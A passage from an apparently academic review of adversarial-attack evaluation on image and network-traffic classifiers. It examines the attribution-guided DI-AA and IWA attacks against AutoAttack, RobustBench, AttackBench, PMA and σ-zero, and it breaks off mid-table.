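DI-AA's rule is easy to follow, but Wang and colleagues also claim that the attack targets the features the network has learned. That claim depends on the attribution map, which is computed using a rule they don't state. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of how attribution methods fail, traces many failures to unstated choices of this kind.

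If DI-AA uses the $z^+$ rule throughout the hidden layers, as Montavon and colleagues recommend, its top-ranked features would probably be much the same whether the attacker wanted to suppress "cat" or "dog". If it uses roots that stay constant, the ranking comes from the gradient and the input, which is close to the gradient map that DI-AA was meant to improve on. The attack could still work in either case, because edges and other strong local patterns may be good places to perturb for any class, and the gradient steps will work with whichever pixels are selected. But it would then succeed because of the image's structure and the gradient, not because of an explanation of what the network had learned.

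The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because they compare DI-AA with other complete attacks, not with the same attack using a different ranking. IWA is the closest to such a control. On undefended networks, it changed fewer features than DI-AA but by a larger total amount. However, the two attacks differ in their settings as well as their maps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maps.

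A simple test could check whether DI-AA's attribution map reflects how the network recognises the true class. The test would keep the attack's loop and gradients but compute the map for a wrong class, or from a copy of the network with random weights in its last layer. If the attack then has to alter many more features to change the label, the original map contained information about how the network recognises the true class. If the number stays about the same, the map's ranking reflects the image itself rather than how the network recognises that class.

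## How is the strength of an attack measured on benchmarks?

Of two attacks run under the same conditions, the stronger is the one that gives the lower measured robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss perturbations that would fool the network. The true value isn't known, and computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*.

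Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on a network's true accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network proven to classify at least 93.32% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.3 per pixel. Their attacks left 93.96% of the digits correctly classified, so the true figure lies between these two values, which are 0.64 percentage points apart. For networks not trained for such proofs, the guaranteed figure is often far too low to be useful, and the best estimate is the accuracy that remains under the strongest attack.

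Researchers can pool several attacks and count an input as broken if any of them breaks it, since one successful perturbation is enough to show that the model isn't robust on that input. The pool is always at least as strong as its best attack, and it is stronger if the other attacks break inputs that the best one misses. Croce and Hein ran four attacks separately on a CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 66.9% and measured robust accuracies of 69.62%, 66.77%, 29.73% and 29.10%. Pooling the four attacks lowered the robust accuracy to 26.93%.

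### AutoAttack

Those four attacks make up AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it because many defences had looked robust only against poorly tuned versions of PGD. They particularly blamed PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss.

The first member, APGD-CE, keeps the cross-entropy loss but adjusts the step size automatically. The initial step size is twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. Its only free parameter is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack sets to 100.

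The second member runs the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}$$

Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the true class, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither this loss nor any prediction, but it shrinks the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true class's logit from about −0.13 to about −0.000000002. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still work with such small values, but with more scaling they round to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy, APGD-CE reduced accuracy to 79.67%, and the attack with the new loss reduced it to 41.16%.

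AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On one defence, aiming at specific classes lowered the measured robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

The third member, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack that also targets nine classes. It looks for the nearest point across a linear approximation of the boundary between the true class and the target, and it was the strongest of the four on several CIFAR-10 defences. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients. It was the weakest member on most CIFAR-10 networks but the best or joint best on all nine MNIST networks.

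Each attack in the AutoAttack ensemble falls well short of the best one on at least some models. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best, while the largest gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD-CE. Across 49 deterministic models, the ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein proposed the ensemble as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

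### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) calls it the most widely used ranking of its kind, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

Croce and colleagues admit only models that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained weights, and the organisers run the test themselves. On CIFAR-10, the attack can change each input value by at most 8/255 (about 0.031) under the L∞ limit, or the whole image by at most 0.5 in L2 distance.

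AutoAttack gives a warning when Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat those that do, so this suggests that the gradients are misleading. The rule came from a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

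In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 models for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget. They include the adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, which were once the usual targets for new attacks.

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
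| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 67 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson's network in first place. The second row shows why the upper bound matters. MeanSparse modifies a trained network's internal features, and it would lead the ranking on AutoAttack's figures alone. A further attack, which replaces the modified step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, cut its score by more than two points and put it behind the network it was meant to improve. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the further attack, compared with 42.66% for the network without it.

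### Comparing minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

RobustBench compares models while holding the attack constant. Comparing attacks is harder, partly because fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks produce different measurements. In this invented example, two attacks try to fool a network on five images. Perturbation sizes are L∞ norms in units of 1/255. The fixed-budget attack runs once with a budget of 8 and uses all of it whenever it succeeds. The last column shows the smallest budget at which it would have succeeded on each image.

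| Image | Minimum-norm attack | Fixed-budget attack, budget 8 | Fixed-budget attack, smallest budget that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | succeeds at 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | succeeds at 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | succeeds at 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | succeeds at 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | fails | 10 |

Success rate and average perturbation size can make a minimum-norm attack look stronger than a fixed-budget attack even when it succeeds less often at the same budget. On five images, for example, a paper could report that the minimum-norm attack succeeds on 100% with an average size of 6.2, while the fixed-budget attack succeeds on 80% with an average size of 8. At a budget of 8, however, the minimum-norm attack succeeds on three images and the fixed-budget attack on four. A minimum-norm attack can reach 100% by making larger changes, so its success rate means little without a limit on their size. The average size is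 equally misleading for a fixed-budget attack, which isn't designed to make changes smaller than the budget allows.

### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench (AAAI 2025) to measure both kinds of attack on one scale. They run each fixed-budget attack ten times per image, doubling or halving the budget until they have one that succeeds and one that fails, then using binary search between the two. This gives the smallest successful perturbation size found for each image, as in the last column of the table.

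Every attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, including all restarts and searches. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and zero gradients, so the attack can make no further progress. The benchmark keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the run, so an attack isn't penalized if its code returns the last perturbation it tried instead of the best.

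The score, called optimality, compares an attack with an imaginary ideal one that uses, for every image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the perturbation size at which the ideal attack has fooled the network on every image. $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the robust accuracy curves of the tested attack and the ideal attack, from zero to $\varepsilon_0$. If the network classifies every clean image correctly, each area is the attack's average perturbation size, with sizes above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$.

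In the invented example, the ideal attack has sizes 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10, which average 5.2, and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10. The minimum-norm attack averages 5.8 after its 12 is capped at 10, so its optimality is 4.2/4.8, or 87.5%. The fixed-budget attack averages 5.4 and scores 95.8%, which reverses the naive ranking. The final score, global optimality, is the average optimality over several networks. A perfect score would only mean that an attack matched the best of those tested, since all of them may have missed a smaller perturbation.

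Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. They put the total at 815 experiments, although the counts they give for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650. The winners differed by norm:

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Optimality | Next on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
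| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% | APGD |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD |

Only the L0 contest on CIFAR-10 had a clear winner. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its length does not determine the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. DI-AA, by contrast, multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed rate.

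An attack's score often depended more on its implementation than on its algorithm. APGD scored 90.9% in L1 on CIFAR-10 with its original code but about 26% in the ART library. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, and the attack ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in L∞, the original APGD code used the cross-entropy loss and reached 39.1%, while another library's version used DLR by default and reached 97%. Some implementations crashed, including one that failed whenever any of its starting points did not fool the network.

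The result tables also show that the TorchAttacks library's version of APGD failed when it processed CIFAR-10 images in batches. It made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never attacked the images. Run on one image at a time, it was among the best L∞ attacks. A researcher who used it in batches as a baseline could easily have concluded that a new attack had beaten APGD.

### The Probability Margin Attack

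AutoAttack is slow, and Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, look for a single attack that comes close to it. Their Probability Margin Attack, or PMA, maximises the difference between two probabilities:

$$L_{pm} = p_{\max} - p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $p_{\max}$ that of the likeliest wrong class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of two cross-entropy losses, one that pushes the image away from the true class and one that pulls it towards the strongest rival. For the first 25 of its 100 steps, PMA works on only one of the two probabilities, and then it switches to the difference.

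Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 of the highest-ranked models from RobustBench, all under L∞ budgets. On every model, PMA gave a lower robust accuracy than any other single attack, but only by 0.03 to 0.22 points. On CIFAR-10, it matched or beat AutoAttack on three of ten models and was at most 0.37 points weaker on the others, in 3% of AutoAttack's time. PMA+, which adds a targeted version of APGD with the same loss, beat AutoAttack on all 29 models by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time AutoAttack took.

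For most of the ten CIFAR-10 models, the upper bound on robust accuracy now seems hard to lower with attacks of this kind. Combining PMA with 16 other attacks brought the robust accuracy of nine models only 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. The tenth model, which mixes a robust network with an ordinary one, fell from 68.06% to 67.07%. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed 68.06% as the best known result for that model.

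PMA may do less well on other models. Unlike DLR, its loss changes when a network's logits are multiplied by a constant. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 3 and 1, multiplying by ten shrinks the loss's derivative with respect to the true logit from about −0.22 to about −0.000000004, so PMA has the same weakness as cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues found that most L∞-robust models on their leaderboard were underconfident, which suits a loss built on probabilities.

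### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of two attacks should use the same model, inputs, perturbation norm, perturbation budget and number of gradient calls for both. Leading attacks now differ so little that a mismatch in any one of these can change their ranking.

The choice of model affects the ranking even when everything else is equal. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, VFGA, an attack that changes few values, had an optimality of 94.3% on one CIFAR-10 network and 66.9% on another. The choice of inputs matters too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a shortened AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images and obtained scores about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. This difference is larger than PMA's lead over the next-best single attack on any of the 29 models.

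Perturbation budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the L∞ limit of 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5. An attack that changes only one value can change it by 0.5 within the L2 budget, which is about 16 times the L∞ limit. This matters for interpretable attacks because some make large changes to a few pixels, which almost always exceed the L∞ limit.

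Attacks limited to the same number of iterations can still use different amounts of computation, because one iteration may involve several passes through the network. AttackBench's limit allows about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. DI-AA takes 17 steps per feature in its CIFAR-10 setting, so it could reach this limit on its 59th feature.

### Do interpretable attacks appear in these benchmarks?

Attribution-guided attacks are almost entirely absent from benchmarks. Neither AutoAttack nor Xie and colleagues' collection of 17 attacks contains any. Cinà and colleagues list JSMA but give no result for it, and the six L0 implementations they ran on CIFAR-10 are all of other attacks. Their list does not include IWA or DI-AA.

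AttackBench includes attacks that change only a few input values, and σ-zero ranks first among these L0 attacks. Its sparse perturbations might count as interpretable in the sense that concerns where a perturbation lies. But AttackBench doesn't measure whether the changed values are grouped together or coincide with a recognisable part of an object, and an attack can raise its L0 optimality only by changing fewer values.

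Therefore, no independent ranking compares JSMA, IWA or DI-AA with the best gradient attacks. The evidence for DI-AA comes from its developers' own experiments, which include a comparison with AutoAttack.

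## Did attribution-guided attacks beat gradient-based ones?

Wang and colleagues tested DI-AA on NSL-KDD, MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacking an ordinary network and one trained with TRADES for each dataset. They compared it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM, which is PGD without the random start), PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and their own IWA. They conclude that DI-AA needs comparatively small perturbations on ordinary networks, that it breaks TRADES networks with the "highest success rate", and that its perturbations transfer to other defended networks.

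Their results support a weaker conclusion. DI-AA changes far fewer input values than most of the baselines, but only one baseline, IWA, is designed to limit that number. On CIFAR-10, DI-AA's perturbations are also many times larger in L2 than Carlini-Wagner's. These results come from the 2021 preprint, and the 2022 journal version may differ in detail.

### Ordinary networks

DI-AA's best result against Carlini-Wagner is on NSL-KDD, the network-traffic records. Both attacks fooled the ordinary network on every record, but DI-AA's perturbations had an average L2 size of 1.76, compared with 3.60 for Carlini-Wagner's.

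However, Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest L2 perturbation and may change any feature, so it could have found every perturbation that DI-AA found. Its perturbations were twice as large on average, which means that its search stopped well short of the minimum. The result therefore shows that Carlini-Wagner was poorly tuned for this network, and is only weak evidence about whether attribution maps help.

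On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed:

| Attack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network | Success rate | Values changed | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-AA | 99.94% | 486 | 1.57 |
| IWA | 98.98% | 182 | 10.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.98% | nearly all 3,072 | 0.14 |

DI-AA leaves about 84% of the image untouched, but its perturbation is 11 times as large as Carlini-Wagner's in L2. IWA changes even fewer values, but shifts them by an average of about three quarters of the full brightness range. Carlini-Wagner's perturbation has an L2 size of 0.14. Spread over the whole image, that is less than one brightness level per value in an 8-bit file, so saving the image could undo some of the attack.

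Wang and colleagues also describe DI-AA's perturbations on ordinary networks as close to or smaller than AutoAttack's. That comparison means little, because AutoAttack works within a fixed perturbation budget, and using less of it doesn't make the attack more successful.

### IWA's baselines

A year before DI-AA's journal publication, Wang and colleagues reported that IWA needed smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner on images. They tested it on three undefended networks: a five-layer network for NSL-KDD with 78.96% accuracy, a small convolutional network for MNIST with 95.38%, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with 95.36%. Each cell below gives the success rate, the average number of values changed and the average L2 size. The IWA row shows results for IUA, the version that unlocks features one at a time, with an L2 penalty. DeepFool treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest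 decision boundary.

| Attack | NSL-KDD | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWA | 93.38%, 4.8, 0.49 | 99.27%, 83, 14.60 | 83.24%, 283, 26.76 |
| FGSM | 86.67%, 61, 0.76 | 63.02%, 746, 21.85 | 58.25%, 3,072, 50.74 |
| BIM | 89.55%, 75, 0.66 | 91.00%, 783, 21.81 | 84.08%, 2,991, 35.97 |
| PGD | 98.62%, 120, 3.02 | 93.90%, 784, 27.95 | 89.87%, 3,072, 66.97 |
| DeepFool | 44.00%, 58, 0.08 | 54.00%, 784, 19.07 | 52.63%, 3,072, 51.20 |
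| Carlini-Wagner | 90.10%, 122, 0.16 | 99.22%, 774, 19.83 | 91.59%, 3,055, 50.19 |

IWA appears to win on all three measures on MNIST, and it has the smallest perturbations on CIFAR-10, but the baseline figures for images are not credible. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are both designed to find small perturbations, yet the average L2 size of their perturbations on CIFAR-10 is within 2% of that of FGSM, which takes one crude step. DeepFool also fooled an undefended network on barely half the images. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues measured success rates of 98.6% for one DeepFool implementation and 84.9% for a worse one, even though four of the five CIFAR-10 networks had defences.

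The most likely cause is a scaling mistake. Wang and colleagues standardised the images, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but their algorithm clips attacked inputs to between 0 and 1. With the usual MNIST values, standardisation turns a black pixel into about −0.42 and a white one into about 2.8, and clipping would then move them to 0 and 1. A typical digit has about 630 black pixels and 100 bright ones, so clipping alone would produce an L2 change of roughly 19, almost exactly the change reported for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. There is no sign of this problem in IWA's own average of 83 changed pixels.

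The DI-AA experiments support this diagnosis. In the IWA paper, Carlini-Wagner's perturbations on CIFAR-10 are nearly twice as large as IWA's, but in the DI-AA paper, IWA's are 72 times as large as Carlini-Wagner's. Standardisation multiplies all sizes by four or five, so it cannot explain this reversal. IWA's apparent advantage over gradient attacks on images therefore seems to come from faulty baselines.

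With an L1 penalty instead of L2, IWA changed 333 pixels per MNIST digit rather than 83, and even the L1 size of its perturbations was five times as large. Wang and colleagues suggest that L1 penalties do not suit images, but leave the reason to future work.

The NSL-KDD results are more persuasive. IWA fooled the network on 93% of the records by changing about five of 122 features, few enough for a person to read. But some features are zeros and ones that encode categories, such as which protocol a connection used. IWA's clipping doesn't restrict changes to whole categories, so it can produce a record that is 70% one protocol, which no real connection could generate.

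### The TRADES networks

DI-AA claims the highest success rate on defended networks, but its results differ greatly across the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, every attack except FGSM succeeded on more than 98% of images. The last column below divides the average L2 size by the square root of the average number of changed values, which roughly indicates how far each changed value moved.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 TRADES network | Success rate | Values changed | L2 size | Change per altered value |
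|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-AA | 100.00% | 439 | 5.48 | 67/255 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.99% | 3,072 | 0.89 | 4/255 |
| PGD | 98.53% | 3,056 | 15.42 | 71/255 |
| IWA | 98.52% | 247 | 5.84 | 95/255 |
| BIM | 98.49% | 3,057 | 15.43 | 71/255 |
| AutoAttack | 98.46% | 3,060 | 6.20 | 29/255 |
| FGSM | 85.37% | 3,060 | 15.82 | 73/255 |

DI-AA beat Carlini-Wagner by one image in 10,000, with perturbations about six times as large. Their average L2 size was 5.48, compared with 0.89 for Carlini-Wagner, and 11 times RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5. Wang and colleagues report average sizes but not success rates at set sizes, so their results do not show how many images either attack would have fooled within that budget. But Carlini-Wagner's average of 0.89 means that at least 83% of its perturbations were smaller than DI-AA's average.

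The fixed-budget attacks also had unequal budgets. PGD moved each value by about 0.28 on average, close to the 0.3 that researchers often allow on MNIST and nine times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. AutoAttack did almost as well with changes less than half as large, but these were still more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, which helps to explain its high success rate. On RobustBench, at 8/255, AutoAttack fools the original TRADES network on only 37% of the images that the network otherwise classifies correctly. Nearly every attack in the comparison nearly always succeeded, so the attacks cannot be ranked by success rate.

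On NSL-KDD, DI-AA and Carlini-Wagner again tied at 100%. IWA reached 88.54%, PGD 60.28%, BIM 25.40%, FGSM 15.84% and AutoAttack 9.24%. AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, so it should not do worse than a single FGSM step with the same budget. Either its budget was smaller or it did not run properly. AutoAttack was designed for images, and its targeted attacks normally aim at nine wrong classes, while NSL-KDD has only five classes.

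DI-AA's most troubling result is on MNIST, where it succeeded on 9.08% of the digits, against 6.53% for AutoAttack. But DI-AA has no limit on perturbation size and can keep unlocking pixels until all 784 are free to change. An attack with that much freedom should succeed almost every time, since it could in principle turn any digit into another. Cinà and colleagues treat a success rate below 100% at unlimited perturbation size as a sign that the attack is flawed.

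Other gradient attacks do not have this difficulty on a similar network. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) tested eight attacks on an MNIST network also trained with TRADES. Seven succeeded on more than 99% of the digits with no limit on the size of the change. Their own attack, σ-zero, succeeded on all the digits and changed a median of nine pixels. The two networks are not the same, but that difference probably doesn't explain a gap between 9% and 100%.

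DI-AA's fixed step rate is a plausible cause of the problem, since pixels hardly move where the gradient is small. Adversarially trained MNIST networks often have uninformative gradients, which may be why the gradient-free Square Attack does so well on them. σ-zero rescales the gradient at every step so that its largest entry is one. If small gradients are DI-AA's problem, the same rescaling should fix it without changing the attribution map.

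### Are DI-AA's perturbations sparse?

DI-AA changed 439 values, compared with 3,072 for Carlini-Wagner, but Wang and colleagues used the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, which does not try to limit how many values change. Carlini and Wagner had also published an L0 version, and other attacks that minimise L0 existed by 2021, but none of these was among the six baselines.

σ-zero, though it came later, gives an idea of what gradients can do without an attribution map. The L0 size has no useful gradient, because it jumps whenever a value starts or stops changing. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation:

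$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.3 in one value counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack sums these counts, divides by the number of input values, and adds the result to a loss that reaches zero once the label is wrong. After each step it resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the network misclassifies the image and lowers it otherwise, so it keeps discarding changes that turn out to be unnecessary. DI-AA cannot discard such changes because it never locks a feature again after unlocking it.

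On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench, σ-zero succeeded on every image and changed a median of 11 values. Older attacks also changed far fewer values than DI-AA's average of 439, with medians of 24 for VFGA, 26 for FMN and 90 for EAD, a 2018 attack that minimises a mixture of L1 and L2. The exact ratio means little because these are medians on one defended network and DI-AA's figure is an average on another, but the choice of network alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

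σ-zero's perturbations may even be smaller in L2. No value can change by more than 1, so a perturbation of 11 values has an L2 size of at most $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3. At least half of σ-zero's perturbations were therefore below DI-AA's average of 5.48 on both counts.

IWA's results also weaken the case for DI-AA's attribution map. On the network defended with TRADES, IWA changed 44% fewer values than DI-AA with nearly the same L2 size, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. A defended network would be expected to require larger perturbations, and it did for DI-AA and Carlini-Wagner, but IWA's L2 size was 10.11 on the ordinary network and only 5.84 on the defended one. IWA's optimiser, Adam, takes steps whose length depends little on the gradient, so the attack may often change pixels more than necessary, whichever map it uses.

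### What did the attack cost?

DI-AA takes 17 gradient steps per feature and changed an average of 486 values on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which implies at least about $486 \times 17 = 8{,}262$ steps per image. The count could differ by a few steps in the last round, and it would be higher if some unlocked values did not move. This is about 16,500 forward and backward passes combined, compared with the 2,000 that σ-zero used in the experiments above, which is AttackBench's limit.

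DI-AA's step count is less unusual next to that of Carlini-Wagner, whose implementations mostly default to about 10,000 steps, according to Cinà and colleagues, who reduced this number to fit AttackBench's limit. DI-AA takes even more steps when it fails. On MNIST it takes 21 steps per pixel, so a digit that survives until every pixel is unlocked requires 16,464 steps. On the TRADES network, this would have happened for about nine digits in ten.

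### Transfer to other defended networks

Wang and colleagues also tested DI-AA's adversarial inputs on seven defended networks without using those networks' gradients. The inputs lowered what they call "robust accuracy" by 16% to 31%. On five of the seven networks, DI-AA caused a larger drop than the comparison attack.

The term is misleading here, because Wang and colleagues use it for a defended network's accuracy on clean inputs. A transferred attack that lowered the original TRADES network's clean accuracy of 84.92% by 31 percentage points would leave 53.92%, more than the 53.08% that AutoAttack leaves.

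The comparison between attacks also needs equal perturbation sizes. A large enough change, even a random one, lowers any network's accuracy, so an attack with no size limit can seem to transfer well just because it changes the image more. Scaling both attacks' perturbations to the same L2 size would help, as would testing random noise of that size on the same pixels. Without these controls, a win on five networks out of seven is weak evidence that DI-AA finds features that different networks share.

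### An independent test of a map

The results for DI-AA and IWA come from their own developers, but JSMA's map has been tested separately, by changing the map and keeping the rest of the attack the same. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) took apart well-known attacks and recombined their losses, maps, starting points and optimisers into 576 attacks, 192 for each of three norms. Patrick McDaniel, a member of the team, had helped invent JSMA.

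On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues measured how many pixels each L0 attack had to change to push the network's accuracy below 1%. JSMA needed 17% of the pixels and ranked about 30th of 192, while the best attack needed 10%. Only about a third of the L0 attacks reached the target at all, so JSMA was a reasonable attack. But attacks almost always did better with a saliency map derived from DeepFool, or with no map, than with JSMA's map. With no map, an attack changes the pixel with the largest gradient at each step.

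Their version of JSMA's map, unlike the original, has no target class and ignores whether a pixel should become brighter or darker. They also found that the ranking of attacks depended heavily on the dataset, the norm and whether the network was adversarially trained, so the result may not hold beyond MNIST. They did not test integrated gradients or deep Taylor decomposition. But the plain gradient was better for choosing pixels to attack than JSMA's map, which was designed for that purpose, and there is no obvious reason why maps designed to explain a prediction would do better than JSMA's.

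## When does interpretability cost an attack strength?

An attack that may change only the pixels on a dog's ear has fewer perturbations to choose from than one that may change the whole image. Every perturbation in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the best perturbation in the larger set is always at least as good. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, write the smallest perturbation that stays within a set of features $S$ as

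$$\varepsilon^*_S = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ gets a wrong label and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \notin S$$

Adding features to $S$ can lower this number but can't raise it. Likewise, it can't reduce the highest loss that a fixed-budget attack can reach.

If an attack confined to important pixels beats an unrestricted one, the unrestricted attack must have missed a perturbation that was available to it. This can easily happen because real attacks take a limited number of gradient steps and may stop at a poor solution. The unrestricted attack can remove any such advantage by starting from the perturbation that the restricted one found and keeping the better of the two results.

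The restriction does not weaken the attack if $S$ contains every value that the best perturbation changes, as *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) points out. How often that happens depends heavily on how one measures the perturbation's size.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier has six inputs with weights 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the correct class leads by a margin of 3. An attack has to lower the score by 3. It can change all six inputs, or only the two with the largest weights, which a simple attribution map would rank first.

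The best attack follows the same pattern as on the four-pixel image, and *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the general rule. The attack changes every value by the same amount under L∞, changes each value in proportion to its weight under L2, and changes only the value with the largest absolute weight under L1. The smallest successful perturbation is therefore the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights under L∞, by the Euclidean length of the weights under L2, and by the largest absolute weight under L1.

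| Inputs the attack may change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3/12 = 0.25 | 3/√32 = 0.53 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| The two heaviest | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| The three lightest | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/√3 = 1.73 | 3/1 = 3.00 |

Keeping to the two heaviest inputs makes the perturbation 71% larger in L∞, 13% larger in L2 and no larger in L1. Under L∞, changing the light inputs as well doesn't make the perturbation larger, so an attack that leaves four inputs alone gives up 5 of the 12 units of weight for no benefit. Under L1, any change to a light input uses up perturbation budget that would have more effect on a heavy one, so the best attack ignores the light inputs anyway. Attacks that change a few readable pixels should therefore look worst under the L∞ limits that most robustness rankings use. Picking the wrong inputs makes the perturbation larger under every norm, as the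 last row shows.

The L1 result also holds only if the heaviest input can move far enough. Suppose no input may change by more than 0.4. The two heaviest can then lower the score by at most 2.8, and the restricted attack fails. The unrestricted attack moves both by 0.4 and the third input by 0.1, for a total change of 0.9. Croce and Hein prove that the best linear step follows this pattern when pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. It pushes the heaviest value to its limit, then the next heaviest, until the budget runs out.

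### How large is the cost on real networks?

The L2 formula carries over well to nonlinear networks. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, restricted perturbations to combinations of $m$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional input space. For a linear classifier, this restriction should increase the smallest perturbation by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. They measured the factor on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. With one direction for every 100 dimensions, the formula predicts a factor of 10, and the measured averages were 4% to 10% higher.

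The same reasoning applies to attacks that choose pixels. If the chosen pixels hold a share $s$ of the squared gradient, a small L2 perturbation restricted to them must be about $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as large to have the same effect. In the linear example, the two heaviest inputs hold 25/32 of the squared weight, which gives the factor of 1.13 found above. A random 5% of the pixels would hold about 5% of the squared gradient, for a factor of 4.5. If 5% of the pixels were chosen using a map and held half of the squared gradient, the factor would be 1.4. For small perturbations, no map can give a lower factor than choosing the same number of pixels by the size of the gradient itself.

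A test by Hsieh and colleagues supports this, and it includes the random ranking that the experiments on DI-AA and IWA lacked. They ranked the features of 100 images with each attribution method, allowed growing numbers of the top-ranked features to change, and used PGD to estimate the smallest successful L2 perturbation at each stage. The numbers below are the areas under the resulting curves, so a lower number means the ranking helped the attack more.

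| Ranking | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
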